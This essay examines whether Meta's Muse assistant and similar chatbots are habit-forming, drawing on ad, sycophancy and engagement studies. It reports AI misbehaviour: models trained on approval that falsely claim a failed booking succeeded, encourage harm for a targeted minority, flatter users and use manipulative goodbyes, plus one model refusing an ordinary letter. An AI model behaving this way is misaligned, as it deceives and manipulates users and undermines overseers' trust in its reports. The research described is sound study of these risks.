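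In February, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads and mocked OpenAI's advertising plans in a Super Bowl commercial (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Now Has Ads*, 2026). This is roughly how Wang described competition working, with one company trying to win customers by refusing to do what another does.

ChatGPT's users have not left in large numbers since it began testing ads. It had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article written when the tests began. By the end of August 2026 it had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, which announced ad sales across Europe, India and the Middle East. TNW's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* called the European launch "a much bigger test of whether people accept ads inside a chatbot". Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads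 expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 1.2 billion.

These totals do not rule out an effect from ads. Some people may have left while a larger number joined, and ChatGPT might have grown faster without ads. OpenAI reported in March that its measures of consumer trust had not changed, but the report covered only the first six weeks in one country. Comparing retention between people who saw ads and people who did not would be more informative.

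Accepting ads is also different from accepting an addictive product. Someone who gets a useful assistant for free may consider seeing a labelled ad for hot sauce a fair exchange. But ChatGPT's growth suggests that people will put up with a change they can plainly see, even when free alternatives are available. They are less likely to leave over a change they can't see, such as an assistant becoming slightly harder to stop using.

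### What would Meta gain and lose?

Competition deters Meta from encouraging overuse only if enough users would leave. Suppose a user is worth $100 a year to Meta in normal use and $120 if the product encourages overuse. Meta earns more by encouraging overuse as long as fewer than one in six users leave, because five users at $120 bring in as much as six at $100. If overuse raised a user's value to only $105, losing about one in twenty users would cancel the gain.

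Meta could gain a great deal from overuse of its feeds. If the 31% estimate applied to its apps today, and revenue fell in line with use, Meta would lose about $19.5 billion a quarter by eliminating that overuse. This only indicates the scale, because the estimate comes from a different period and partly from other companies' apps. A very large number of users would have to leave before Meta gave up that much voluntarily.

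Meta has much less to gain from making an assistant addictive if commissions and subscriptions pay for it. Idle conversation with Muse costs Meta money, so it isn't worth losing even a few users over. Wang's argument is fairly convincing for the current product, but it becomes weaker if Meta adds advertising or uses the assistant to bring people back to Reels.

This depends heavily on the rest of a company's business. Unlike Meta, OpenAI could still give up advertising without endangering the company. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday shopping peak, up from $2 billion before, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure is a little over 1% of what Meta earns from ads.

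### Does adoption prove that an assistant serves people?

Zuckerberg's August essay takes Wang's argument further. He reasons that if people adopt only agents that serve their interests, then adoption and scrutiny by billions of people would show that companies had solved alignment.

Daly calls this a circle and answers it with Facebook, which billions of people also used. "Adoption only proves adoption", he writes.

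The argument isn't circular. If people adopted only agents that served them, mass adoption would prove that the agents did so. But Facebook is a good reason to doubt that premise. People adopt products that serve them well enough, or better than the alternatives, or because others have them. The students who asked for $47 to give up Instagram had all adopted it, yet many would have paid to see it gone.

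Zuckerberg's better point is about scrutiny, which Daly passes over. Billions of users will find many faults. Zuckerberg's example of a badly aligned model is one that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. The person who wanted the letter would notice that at once, complain and perhaps switch to another assistant. But users see only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether the assistant keeps people talking a little longer than it did last year, which Meta can see from its records.

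Adoption is still some evidence. Suppose an excellent free assistant from Meta has a 90% chance of reaching a billion users, and an equally clever one that encourages overuse has an 80% chance. If someone thought the two equally likely beforehand, seeing a billion users should make them 53% confident that Meta had built the better one. The percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would change the estimate by a similarly small amount, because a useful free product from Meta is likely to become popular either way.

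### The case for Wang

Wang's argument is strongest for assistants that perform tasks. If two agents look for a flight, their user can compare the prices in a minute and use the better agent next time. Switching agents for a single errand is easy, and neither company can hide a bad result behind a pleasant conversation. If personal superintelligence mainly runs errands, as several of Wang's examples suggest, competition should keep Meta honest about most of them.

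People who distrust advertising can also pay to avoid it, but few have. Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, a reported 35 million, or about 4%, subscribed to the Plus or Pro plans. In many markets, a careful minority of customers protects the rest, because a company that wants their business has to improve the product it sells to everyone. A personal AI weakens this protection because it can behave differently with each user. Meta could satisfy the careful users without changing anything for the others.

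Companies could make money by helping people stop. The $4.20 that participants offered for three weeks of time limits comes to about $73 a year. At a low estimate of $300 in yearly revenue from an American user, the 16% cut in use that the limits produced would cost Meta $48. On these figures, Meta could sell its heaviest users a tool for using Instagram less and earn more than it lost. The comparison is rough, since the limits in the experiment also covered other companies' apps, and Apple and Google already offer time limits free. But most of those limits let people override them immediately. People might pay for an assistant that knew their plans and made them wait five minutes before reopening Reels, and a rival with no feed of its own would have good reason to build one.

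Meta also has a reputational reason to be careful. Years of bad publicity about children and social media have left it with less goodwill than its competitors, and a scandal over an assistant that knows people's medical history could drive away users who forgave it for Instagram's problems. But this pressure works best on scandals, and overuse seldom causes one. Instagram use has kept growing since the first reports about the app and teenage girls appeared in 2021.

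Regulation and lawsuits can address harm that users overlook or tolerate. After the verdict against Meta in Los Angeles, a company that designs an assistant carelessly has to consider how a jury might judge the design. Allcott and colleagues write that such liability could give platforms stronger incentives to consider the harm their designs cause. This strengthens Wang's claim that Meta's incentives favour responsible behaviour, although the pressure comes from courts rather than competitors.

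Courts and regulators would still need a way to tell an addictive feature from one that is merely good. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether people would choose in advance to do without the feature. Many might choose to do without an infinite feed. It is much harder to guess what they would choose for an assistant that remembers what its user said last month and follows up on it, and the answer may differ between someone training for a race and someone with nobody else to talk to.

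## Can AI assistants be habit-forming, and how is that measured?

An AI assistant has no endless feed, but it can flatter people, object when they say goodbye or end every answer with another question. Experiments show that some of these behaviours lengthen conversations or make people more eager to return. It is harder to establish whether an assistant creates a lasting habit, partly because people use "addictive" to mean several different things.

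### Heavy use, dependence and addiction

Time spent using an assistant can be a misleading measure of dependence. A translator may work with one for six hours a day and stop without difficulty, while someone else may talk to one for ten minutes a night and be unable to sleep without it. In a company's usage records, the translator would look like the more dependent of the two.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence needed |
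|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A lot of time, messages or visits | Usage records |
| Habit formation | Using the product now makes a person want it more later | An experiment that changes use for a while and tracks it afterwards |
| Dependence | A person needs the product or feels distress without it | Questionnaires, and observation of what happens when access stops |
| Addiction | Compulsive use that continues despite serious harm | Clinical assessment over time, including failed attempts to stop |

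Researchers often ask about harm separately from dependence, because dependence can be harmless. A blind student, for example, may depend on an assistant that reads textbooks aloud and be much better off for it.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing questionnaire scales of AI dependence did not match participants' own sense of being dependent. Its groups differed in how often they used chatbots, but not in how long their sessions lasted. If that holds more widely, a rule about long sessions would miss someone who consults an assistant forty times a day for a minute each time.

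Most evidence for addiction in the strict sense comes from personal accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) sorts such accounts into escapist role-play, attachment to an artificial companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes". People in the last group compulsively ask open-ended questions until their responsibilities and well-being suffer, which could happen with any general assistant. But people who post about their addiction are self-selected, so their accounts can't show how common it is.

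### Rewarding approval and return visits

Developers usually train assistants on human judgements. People compare answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But people sometimes prefer answers that are bad for them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses **sycophancy** to describe models seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In practice, this means flattering users or agreeing with them even when that goes against the facts or their interests.

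A company can also train on what people do. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai Research did this in an app of **companion chatbots**, which are chatbots designed for an ongoing social or emotional relationship with the user. The simplest version works like this:

1. The company records each reply from the chatbot and whether the user wrote back.
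2. A reply that the user answered gets a label of 1, and one that ended the conversation gets a 0.
3. A reward model learns to predict these labels from the text of the conversation.
4. From then on, the chatbot drafts four replies to each message, and the app sends the one with the highest score.

In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, a refined version of the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of people who kept coming back, by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer when they find a chatbot captivating. That is often true of an entertainment app, but Kleinberg and colleagues warn against this kind of inference from use to benefit.

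Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed. Nine in ten of the chatbot's possible replies wish her good night, and she puts the phone down, so they get a 0. In the tenth, the chatbot says it has been meaning to tell her something, and she writes back, so that reply gets a 1. If the reward model learns this pattern perfectly, the app will send a hook like this whenever at least one of the four drafts it chooses from contains one, which happens 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If the company then retrained the chatbot to write like the replies it had sent, 34% of all drafts would contain hooks, and the app would send one 81% of the time, without anyone having instructed it to keep people up at night. Irvine and colleagues proposed retraining their chatbot this way but had not yet done so.

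Rewarding approval can cause problems in a general assistant too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it after early trials suggested that users liked it.

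The quick reversal supports Wang's view that a company can't get away with a bad assistant for long. But the flattery in that update was crude, and a slightly milder version would have passed the same trials and been less likely to cause a backlash.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant had to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Simulated users tended to rate it lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to use drugs or steal.

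Most worryingly, when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers chose situations in which they expected problems, and simulated users are easier to fool than real ones. A real traveller would find out about the booking at the airport, but someone whose bad habit an assistant encourages may never discover that it advised other people differently.

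Training on approval doesn't always increase flattery much. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports preliminary tests on 100 poems in which training with one reward model, Starling-RM, made an assistant only marginally more sycophantic. Even before that training, the assistant praised poems more when users said they liked them, so the flattery had an earlier source. The choice of reward evidently matters a great deal, and outsiders usually can't see which one a company uses.

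### What flattery does to people

Assistants take their users' side more than other people do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3, and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had blamed the poster, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time on average.

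Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had told one version to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who got the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

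These figures compare a flatterer with a critic, so they probably overstate the difference between a flatterer and a neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, but didn't check whether they came back. Despite the word "dependence" in the title, the result is evidence of a preference that might lead to heavier use.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) adds some support from a longer experiment. The paper reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users of a sycophantic assistant were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their interactions with real people. When participants could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic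 one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Wang said Meta's AI would help people deepen their relationships, but a flattering assistant could weaken them even while its users rated it highly.

### Goodbyes and follow-up questions

When a user says goodbye, a chatbot has an obvious opportunity to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to software. Across three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

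They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a user on six companion apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two people judged the chatbot's reply. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, hinted at something it had not yet said, or described grabbing the user by the arm. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, which shows that a chatbot can be warm without pressuring users to stay.

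The audit cannot show whether a company intended these replies. Characters in romantic fiction also beg people to stay, and a chatbot might have learned to do the same from its training text. Chai had openly rewarded longer conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five commercial apps that manipulated users, so the reward alone does not explain the ranking.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. All the other tactics also increased the number of messages, but by less.

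Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. Among the people whose continued conversations the researchers read, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. This is a clear case of a measure of engagement rising without any benefit to the user.

The effect lasted less than a minute and a half on average after a single conversation, so it shows delay rather than habit. Another experiment partly supports Wang's side, because the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app. Needy and coercive messages provoked these reactions most strongly. The teasing message was the most effective and drew very few complaints in the conversations the researchers read, so competition is least likely to eliminate it.

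General assistants seldom pressure users to stay, but they do ask follow-up questions. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) compared similar points in real conversations and found that users generally engaged more after a chatbot's curious questions than after other questions, for instance by writing longer replies, though results varied between datasets. That may be good for the user. An assistant should ask about allergies before it plans a week of meals, for example. A follow-up is more suspicious when the plan is already finished and the assistant offers something the user doesn't need for it, such as the history of one of the dishes.

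Emotional messages are also associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This doesn't prove that the messages made the conversations longer, because users who want a long romantic conversation are likely to start one.

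When an assistant sends the first message, it can bring back people who have already left. A reminder about a hospital appointment is useful, but a note saying that the assistant has been thinking about the user's weekend may exist only to get a reply. If a company trains or tests these messages by counting how many people return, both look like successes.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

The largest early trial of ordinary chatbot use came from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or free conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence (distress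 at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

People used the more expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. At equal amounts of use, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text. Emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower with the expressive voice than with text, on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day.

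People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting levels. This does not show that chatbots make people lonely, because the researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, and loneliness may have led people to use it more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain the fall.

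Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the typical participant showed very little dependence. But averages may hide the most affected users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

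*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how a habit develops. It separated "liking", the pleasure people get from something, from "wanting", the urge to continue it. In addiction, a person can want something more while enjoying it less.

The researchers altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, which ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. The eager ones joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

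At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left users about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Users did not find them any more helpful.

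About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Some of them would fall into this group by chance, because it is defined only by whether two measures went up or down. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a colder one, or one extra person in every 23. When people also talked about their feelings instead of politics, the difference was one extra person in every 11.

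Kirk and colleagues fixed the number of sessions, so they could measure sadness and intentions but not whether anyone would have used the chatbot more. They found no effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health, loneliness or social contact. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations also made little difference, although users clearly noticed it. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but has no evidence that it generally does. For now, there is better reason to worry that memory discourages users from switching to another assistant than that it makes them struggle to stop using one.

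A company that trains its assistant on people's ratings of single conversations will pick the warmer version, because it makes a better first impression. People found a moderately relationship-seeking version most appealing, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to it.

Longer-term evidence exists only for companion chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them after an average of 12 months. Those who kept up their social use of chatbots had lower well-being, mainly because they saw other people less. But the survey did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so an unhappy year could have caused both the isolation and the chatting. Nearly two-thirds of the participants were also missing from the second round. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which talking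 to an AI companion relieved loneliness. Companions may help in the short term and still be a poor substitute for friends over a year.

### Two weeks without one

In the best test so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and detected any messages participants sent through ChatGPT on other devices. Of the participants, 84% said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, so most were not looking for company.

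The group that stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the other group, a small effect. They also had more contact with people. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT, as they normally would. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on mood or broader well-being.

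This result complicates Wang's claim because it doesn't depend on flattery or compulsion. An assistant that answers a question quickly and well can remove a reason to call a parent. On the other hand, people who lose a useful tool have to ask someone instead, and some of those conversations are unwelcome to one or both people.

People who gave up AI did not spend significantly more time working. This could mean that assistants had not been saving them much time, but they may also have got less done without one, since the experiment recorded hours and not output. Zhao and colleagues accept that AI benefits productivity and do not recommend giving it up.

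The experiment also directly tested habit formation. Two weeks after it ended, the people who had stopped for longer said they were using AI less than the others, much as the paid participants in Allcott and colleagues' social media study had kept their use down. Records from the 326 participants who shared them showed the same pattern, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The results hint that ChatGPT use is habit-forming in the economist's sense, but they are not yet good evidence of it.

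The study has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect to become more sociable may report that they have. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. In the two-week group, 86% finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the others, though a reanalysis that accounted for this difference gave similar results. About a fifth of those in the two-week group who finished broke the rules at some point, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

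### Advertising inside answers

An assistant can work against its user without taking more of their time. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book to keep.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
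| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Placement had little effect, and persuasion had a very large one. The label made no statistically significant difference. Only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot was openly persuasive, and 15% did when it hid its aim.

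If OpenAI keeps ads from affecting ChatGPT's answers, as it says it does, the ads are closer to the neutral listing than to the salesman. The experiment also involved a free book, and people might check a $200 order more carefully. But the experiment casts doubt on the assumption in Wang's incentive argument that users can tell when an assistant isn't serving them.

People's stated opinions of such ads are a poor guide to what they will tolerate. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people in April 2025, and only 4.2% found ads in chatbot answers acceptable. ChatGPT has still kept growing with ads placed outside its answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collects people's preferences among answers that differ only in where an ad appears. These preferences could help a company find the least irritating position, but they would not show whether the ad had led someone to buy the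 wrong thing.

### Tests for manipulative design

Trials with people are slow, so researchers also test models directly. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts intended to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including sycophancy and what they call user retention. They gave each prompt once to 14 models, and three other AI models judged the replies.

On average, the models showed the user-retention behaviour in 77% of replies. Meta's Llama 3 70B had the highest rate at 97%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest at 41%. All 14 models are older than Muse Spark, so the scores are weak evidence about Meta's current assistant.

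The test counts a reply as "user retention" if the model tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. The test involves no users, so it can't measure whether people stay longer or come back. A model with a higher score might even keep fewer users, since Kirk and colleagues found that very relationship-seeking versions appealed to people less than moderate ones.

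DarkBench also misses much of what makes a product hard to leave. It scores single replies, so it doesn't measure how a chatbot behaves at the end of a long conversation or after a month. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the private instructions companies add to their products, and that a model in a phone app might nag people with notifications. An assistant could still send six messages a day even if the model it is built on has a good score.

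Measured rates of sycophancy also depend on how it is defined. Models were sycophantic in only 13% of replies on DarkBench, which tests for slight dishonesty that reinforces a user's beliefs. Cheng and colleagues looked for approval of what users had done and found far more sycophancy. Standard tests can also miss manipulation that targets a few people. Williams and colleagues found that their models often scored no worse on existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity after becoming manipulative.

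### Measurements that would separate help from holding attention

One candidate measure is goals completed per minute. The assistant would ask people what they wanted to get done, check a day later whether they had done it, and divide the number of completed goals by the time they spent. Suppose one version of an assistant helps a user finish 8 errands out of 10 in 40 minutes, and another helps the same user finish 9 in 75 minutes. The first scores higher, at 0.20 goals a minute against 0.12, because the second takes 35 more minutes to finish one more errand. A product team might still prefer the second, since it has a higher completion rate and much more use.

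The measure suits tasks like booking flights and filling in forms better than it suits conversation. Someone who wants to talk about a bereavement has no use for a faster assistant. A company could also improve its score by steering people towards easy errands or counting one errand as three. And an assistant would get full marks for planning a birthday party that the user would rather have planned with a friend.

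Asking about regret covers some of these cases. Kirk and colleagues found that early enthusiasm for the warmer chatbots faded over the month, so asking people the next day or the next month whether the time was well spent would be more useful than a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. But people can regret only what they know about. In the book experiment, those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept their books as often as anyone else until the researchers told them about the sponsorship. After that, about 5 percentage points fewer chose to keep the book over a dollar in cash.

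Randomised periods without the product avoid this problem because they don't require people to understand how the assistant affects them. A company could also remove one feature at a time, such as follow-up questions, for half of its users. If those users spent less time with the assistant than the other half, but finished as many errands and were just as satisfied a month later, the questions had kept people using the assistant longer and done little else. If they finished fewer errands, the questions had been helping. The same test would work for memory, unprompted messages and the wording of goodbyes.

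Such trials need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations in a simple comparison of two groups. If the harm falls on only 2% of users, even a large effect of one standard deviation on each of them shifts the average by 0.02 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 39,000 people in each group. None of the trials that followed people for weeks came near that size, so they could easily have missed serious harm to a small minority. Meta could run a trial that large with less than 1% of Muse's users.

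## What do Meta's AI products do in practice?

Wang announced a video feed called Vibes less than five months before he rejected the idea of leaving people "passively staring at screens". Meta launched Vibes on 25 September 2025. It shows short AI-generated clips in the Meta AI app and on its website. Meta presented it as a creative tool. People can make a clip from a written description, or rework someone else's and post the result. Meta also said the feed would become more personalised over time.

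Someone who spends an evening animating a child's drawing is active in the sense Wang described, unlike someone who swipes through other people's clips. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates* reports that management said on the October 2025 earnings call that retention looked good and usage was growing week over week. Vibes could have achieved both by attracting either kind of user.

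### Chatbots and characters before the speech

Meta was also training chatbots to start conversations. In July 2025 Business Insider described leaked guidelines for contractors working on custom chatbots, which people make with Meta's AI Studio. A chatbot could follow up only with someone who had started a conversation and sent at least five messages within two weeks, and it had to stop if that person ignored the first follow-up. The guidelines listed re-engagement and retention among the aims. Meta confirmed it was testing the follow-ups and said they let people continue exploring topics that interested them.

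These limits are sensible and tighter than most apps' limits on notifications. But a message sent to retain users brings them back whether or not they have anything left to do. The guidelines date from about the time Wang joined Meta, so they are better evidence of the company's habits than of his plans.

Meta's AI characters, chatbots with a name and a personality, are its closest product to companion chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine, said the passages allowing this were a mistake and removed them. In October it promised controls that would let parents switch off one-to-one chats with the characters. In January 2026, the month before Wang's speech, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version.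 Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant.

The suspension counts in Meta's favour because the company gave up some use of a product to protect people. But it followed a scandal and came shortly before the New Mexico trial, and adults kept their access.

In July 2026, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, discussed AI companions with Kantrowitz (2026) in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. He said that people would differ widely in how much personality they wanted from an AI and that the market would provide for them. He wanted only one reliable assistant for himself and tried not to judge other people's choices. This position is tolerant but sets a lower standard than Wang did. If many people want an artificial friend to talk to every evening, the market will supply one, even if it makes them less active.

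Bosworth expected most people to benefit mainly by having more time for those they love. He said AI already let him spend less time at his computer. That may well be true, but a senior executive with a lot of office work to hand over is not a typical user.

In the 2025 interview with Stripe, before the newer models arrived, Zuckerberg said about a billion people a month were using Meta AI, the general assistant, across Meta's apps. He also said his teams set their goals by asking what would become "the most used AI". Yet in April 2026, ARY News' *Muse Spark* described the separate Meta AI app as "lightly-used". Most of the billion had probably come across the assistant after opening WhatsApp or Instagram for some other reason.

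### Muse Spark and its successors

Muse Spark replaced Meta's older Llama models in the Meta AI app and website on 8 April 2026. Meta gave the example of planning a family trip to Florida, where one agent drafts the itinerary while another compares Orlando with the Keys and a third looks for things the children would enjoy. This could save parents an evening of reading, although Meta's announcement covered only planning the trip, not booking it.

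The new model also answers some health questions that involve images or charts, and estimates the calories in a photographed meal. Meta said it worked with a team of physicians on this because health is one of the main reasons people turn to AI. A shopping mode suggests clothes, furniture and presents, drawing on posts by creators and brands.

On 12 May Meta announced that Muse Spark was starting to power the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads. Meta also began gradually releasing the model on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the United States and Canada. Users of the Meta AI app could now interrupt the assistant while it was speaking, or point their phone's camera at something and ask about it. The shopping mode added second-hand goods from Facebook Marketplace, with a map of where each item was.

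Meta was also testing "side chats", which let someone in a group conversation tap an icon and privately ask the AI about the discussion. This would help a person who has missed eighty messages about a weekend away. But it also removes a reason to ask a friend, and people who gave up AI in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues regained that kind of contact.

Meta updated Muse Spark quickly after that. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) covered version 1.1 in July. On 2 September, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that, by Meta's account, version 1.3 was significantly better at coding and carrying out tasks. Wang said the update would help with upcoming products such as personal agents. By October Meta had also released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in a statement quoted in *Meta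 Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

### What the Muse agent does

Zuckerberg said on the first-quarter earnings call in April that Meta wanted to go beyond an assistant and build agents that understand people's goals and "work day and night to help you achieve them", as Dataconomy reported. Muse, launched on 8 September, is the first product that tries to do this. People give it instructions as they would text a friend, in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp.

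Muse can do much of what Wang described in February, at least according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

| Wang's example in February 2026 | Closest feature | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Following a plan for diet, exercise and sleep | Muse draws up a plan for a goal and adjusts it when the user's life changes | September 2026 |
| Putting on an event | Muse suggests a menu, recalls guests' dietary restrictions and sends the invitations | September 2026 |
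| Travelling more | Meta AI compares destinations and drafts itineraries; Muse books travel | April 2026; September 2026 |
| Being a better friend | Muse remembers details about friends that the user mentioned only once | September 2026 |

Meta deserves credit for getting from a speech to a working product in seven months. The health features are the least complete. The Meta AI app could connect to Garmin's fitness devices by July, but Bosworth said an assistant that linked someone's training goal to their nutrition and everything else that mattered was still many steps away.

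There is little independent evidence of how well Muse works. AInauten, a German AI news site, summarises a test by The Verge in which shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, though the agent gathered far more personal information on its own than the tester expected. The best evidence from real use is for shopping. Osmonbekov reports that people bought so much in the first week that Meta had to ask Stripe, its payments partner, to raise credit limits.

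When Muse buys something, the user approves the total in the chat, and Stripe completes the payment without showing Muse the card details. More than a million businesses accept the quickest form of checkout. For purchases from other businesses, Stripe issues a card number that works only for the approved purchase. An order that would otherwise take half an hour of comparing shops might take the user thirty seconds.

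Bookings depend on whether other companies allow them. Resy, which handles restaurant reservations, will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. Someone who asks Muse to book a table could lose their Resy account and still not get the table. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a shared standard for agents that deal with businesses, but Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects uneven adoption because some businesses do not want to give up direct contact with their customers.

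Muse also has to ask permission before it does anything sensitive, such as sending an email. A second agent, called Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and decides whether to allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Each request brings the user back to the app, and Meta's executives told Axios that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. Muse therefore carries out low-risk tasks that the user has already authorised without asking again, which should save the user time and reduce careless approvals.

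### Which features finish tasks?

A feature finishes a task if the user can say beforehand what would count as done and nothing in the feature encourages more use after that. It prompts return visits if its main result is another visit. Few of Meta's features fall entirely into one group.

| Feature | Likely effect | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
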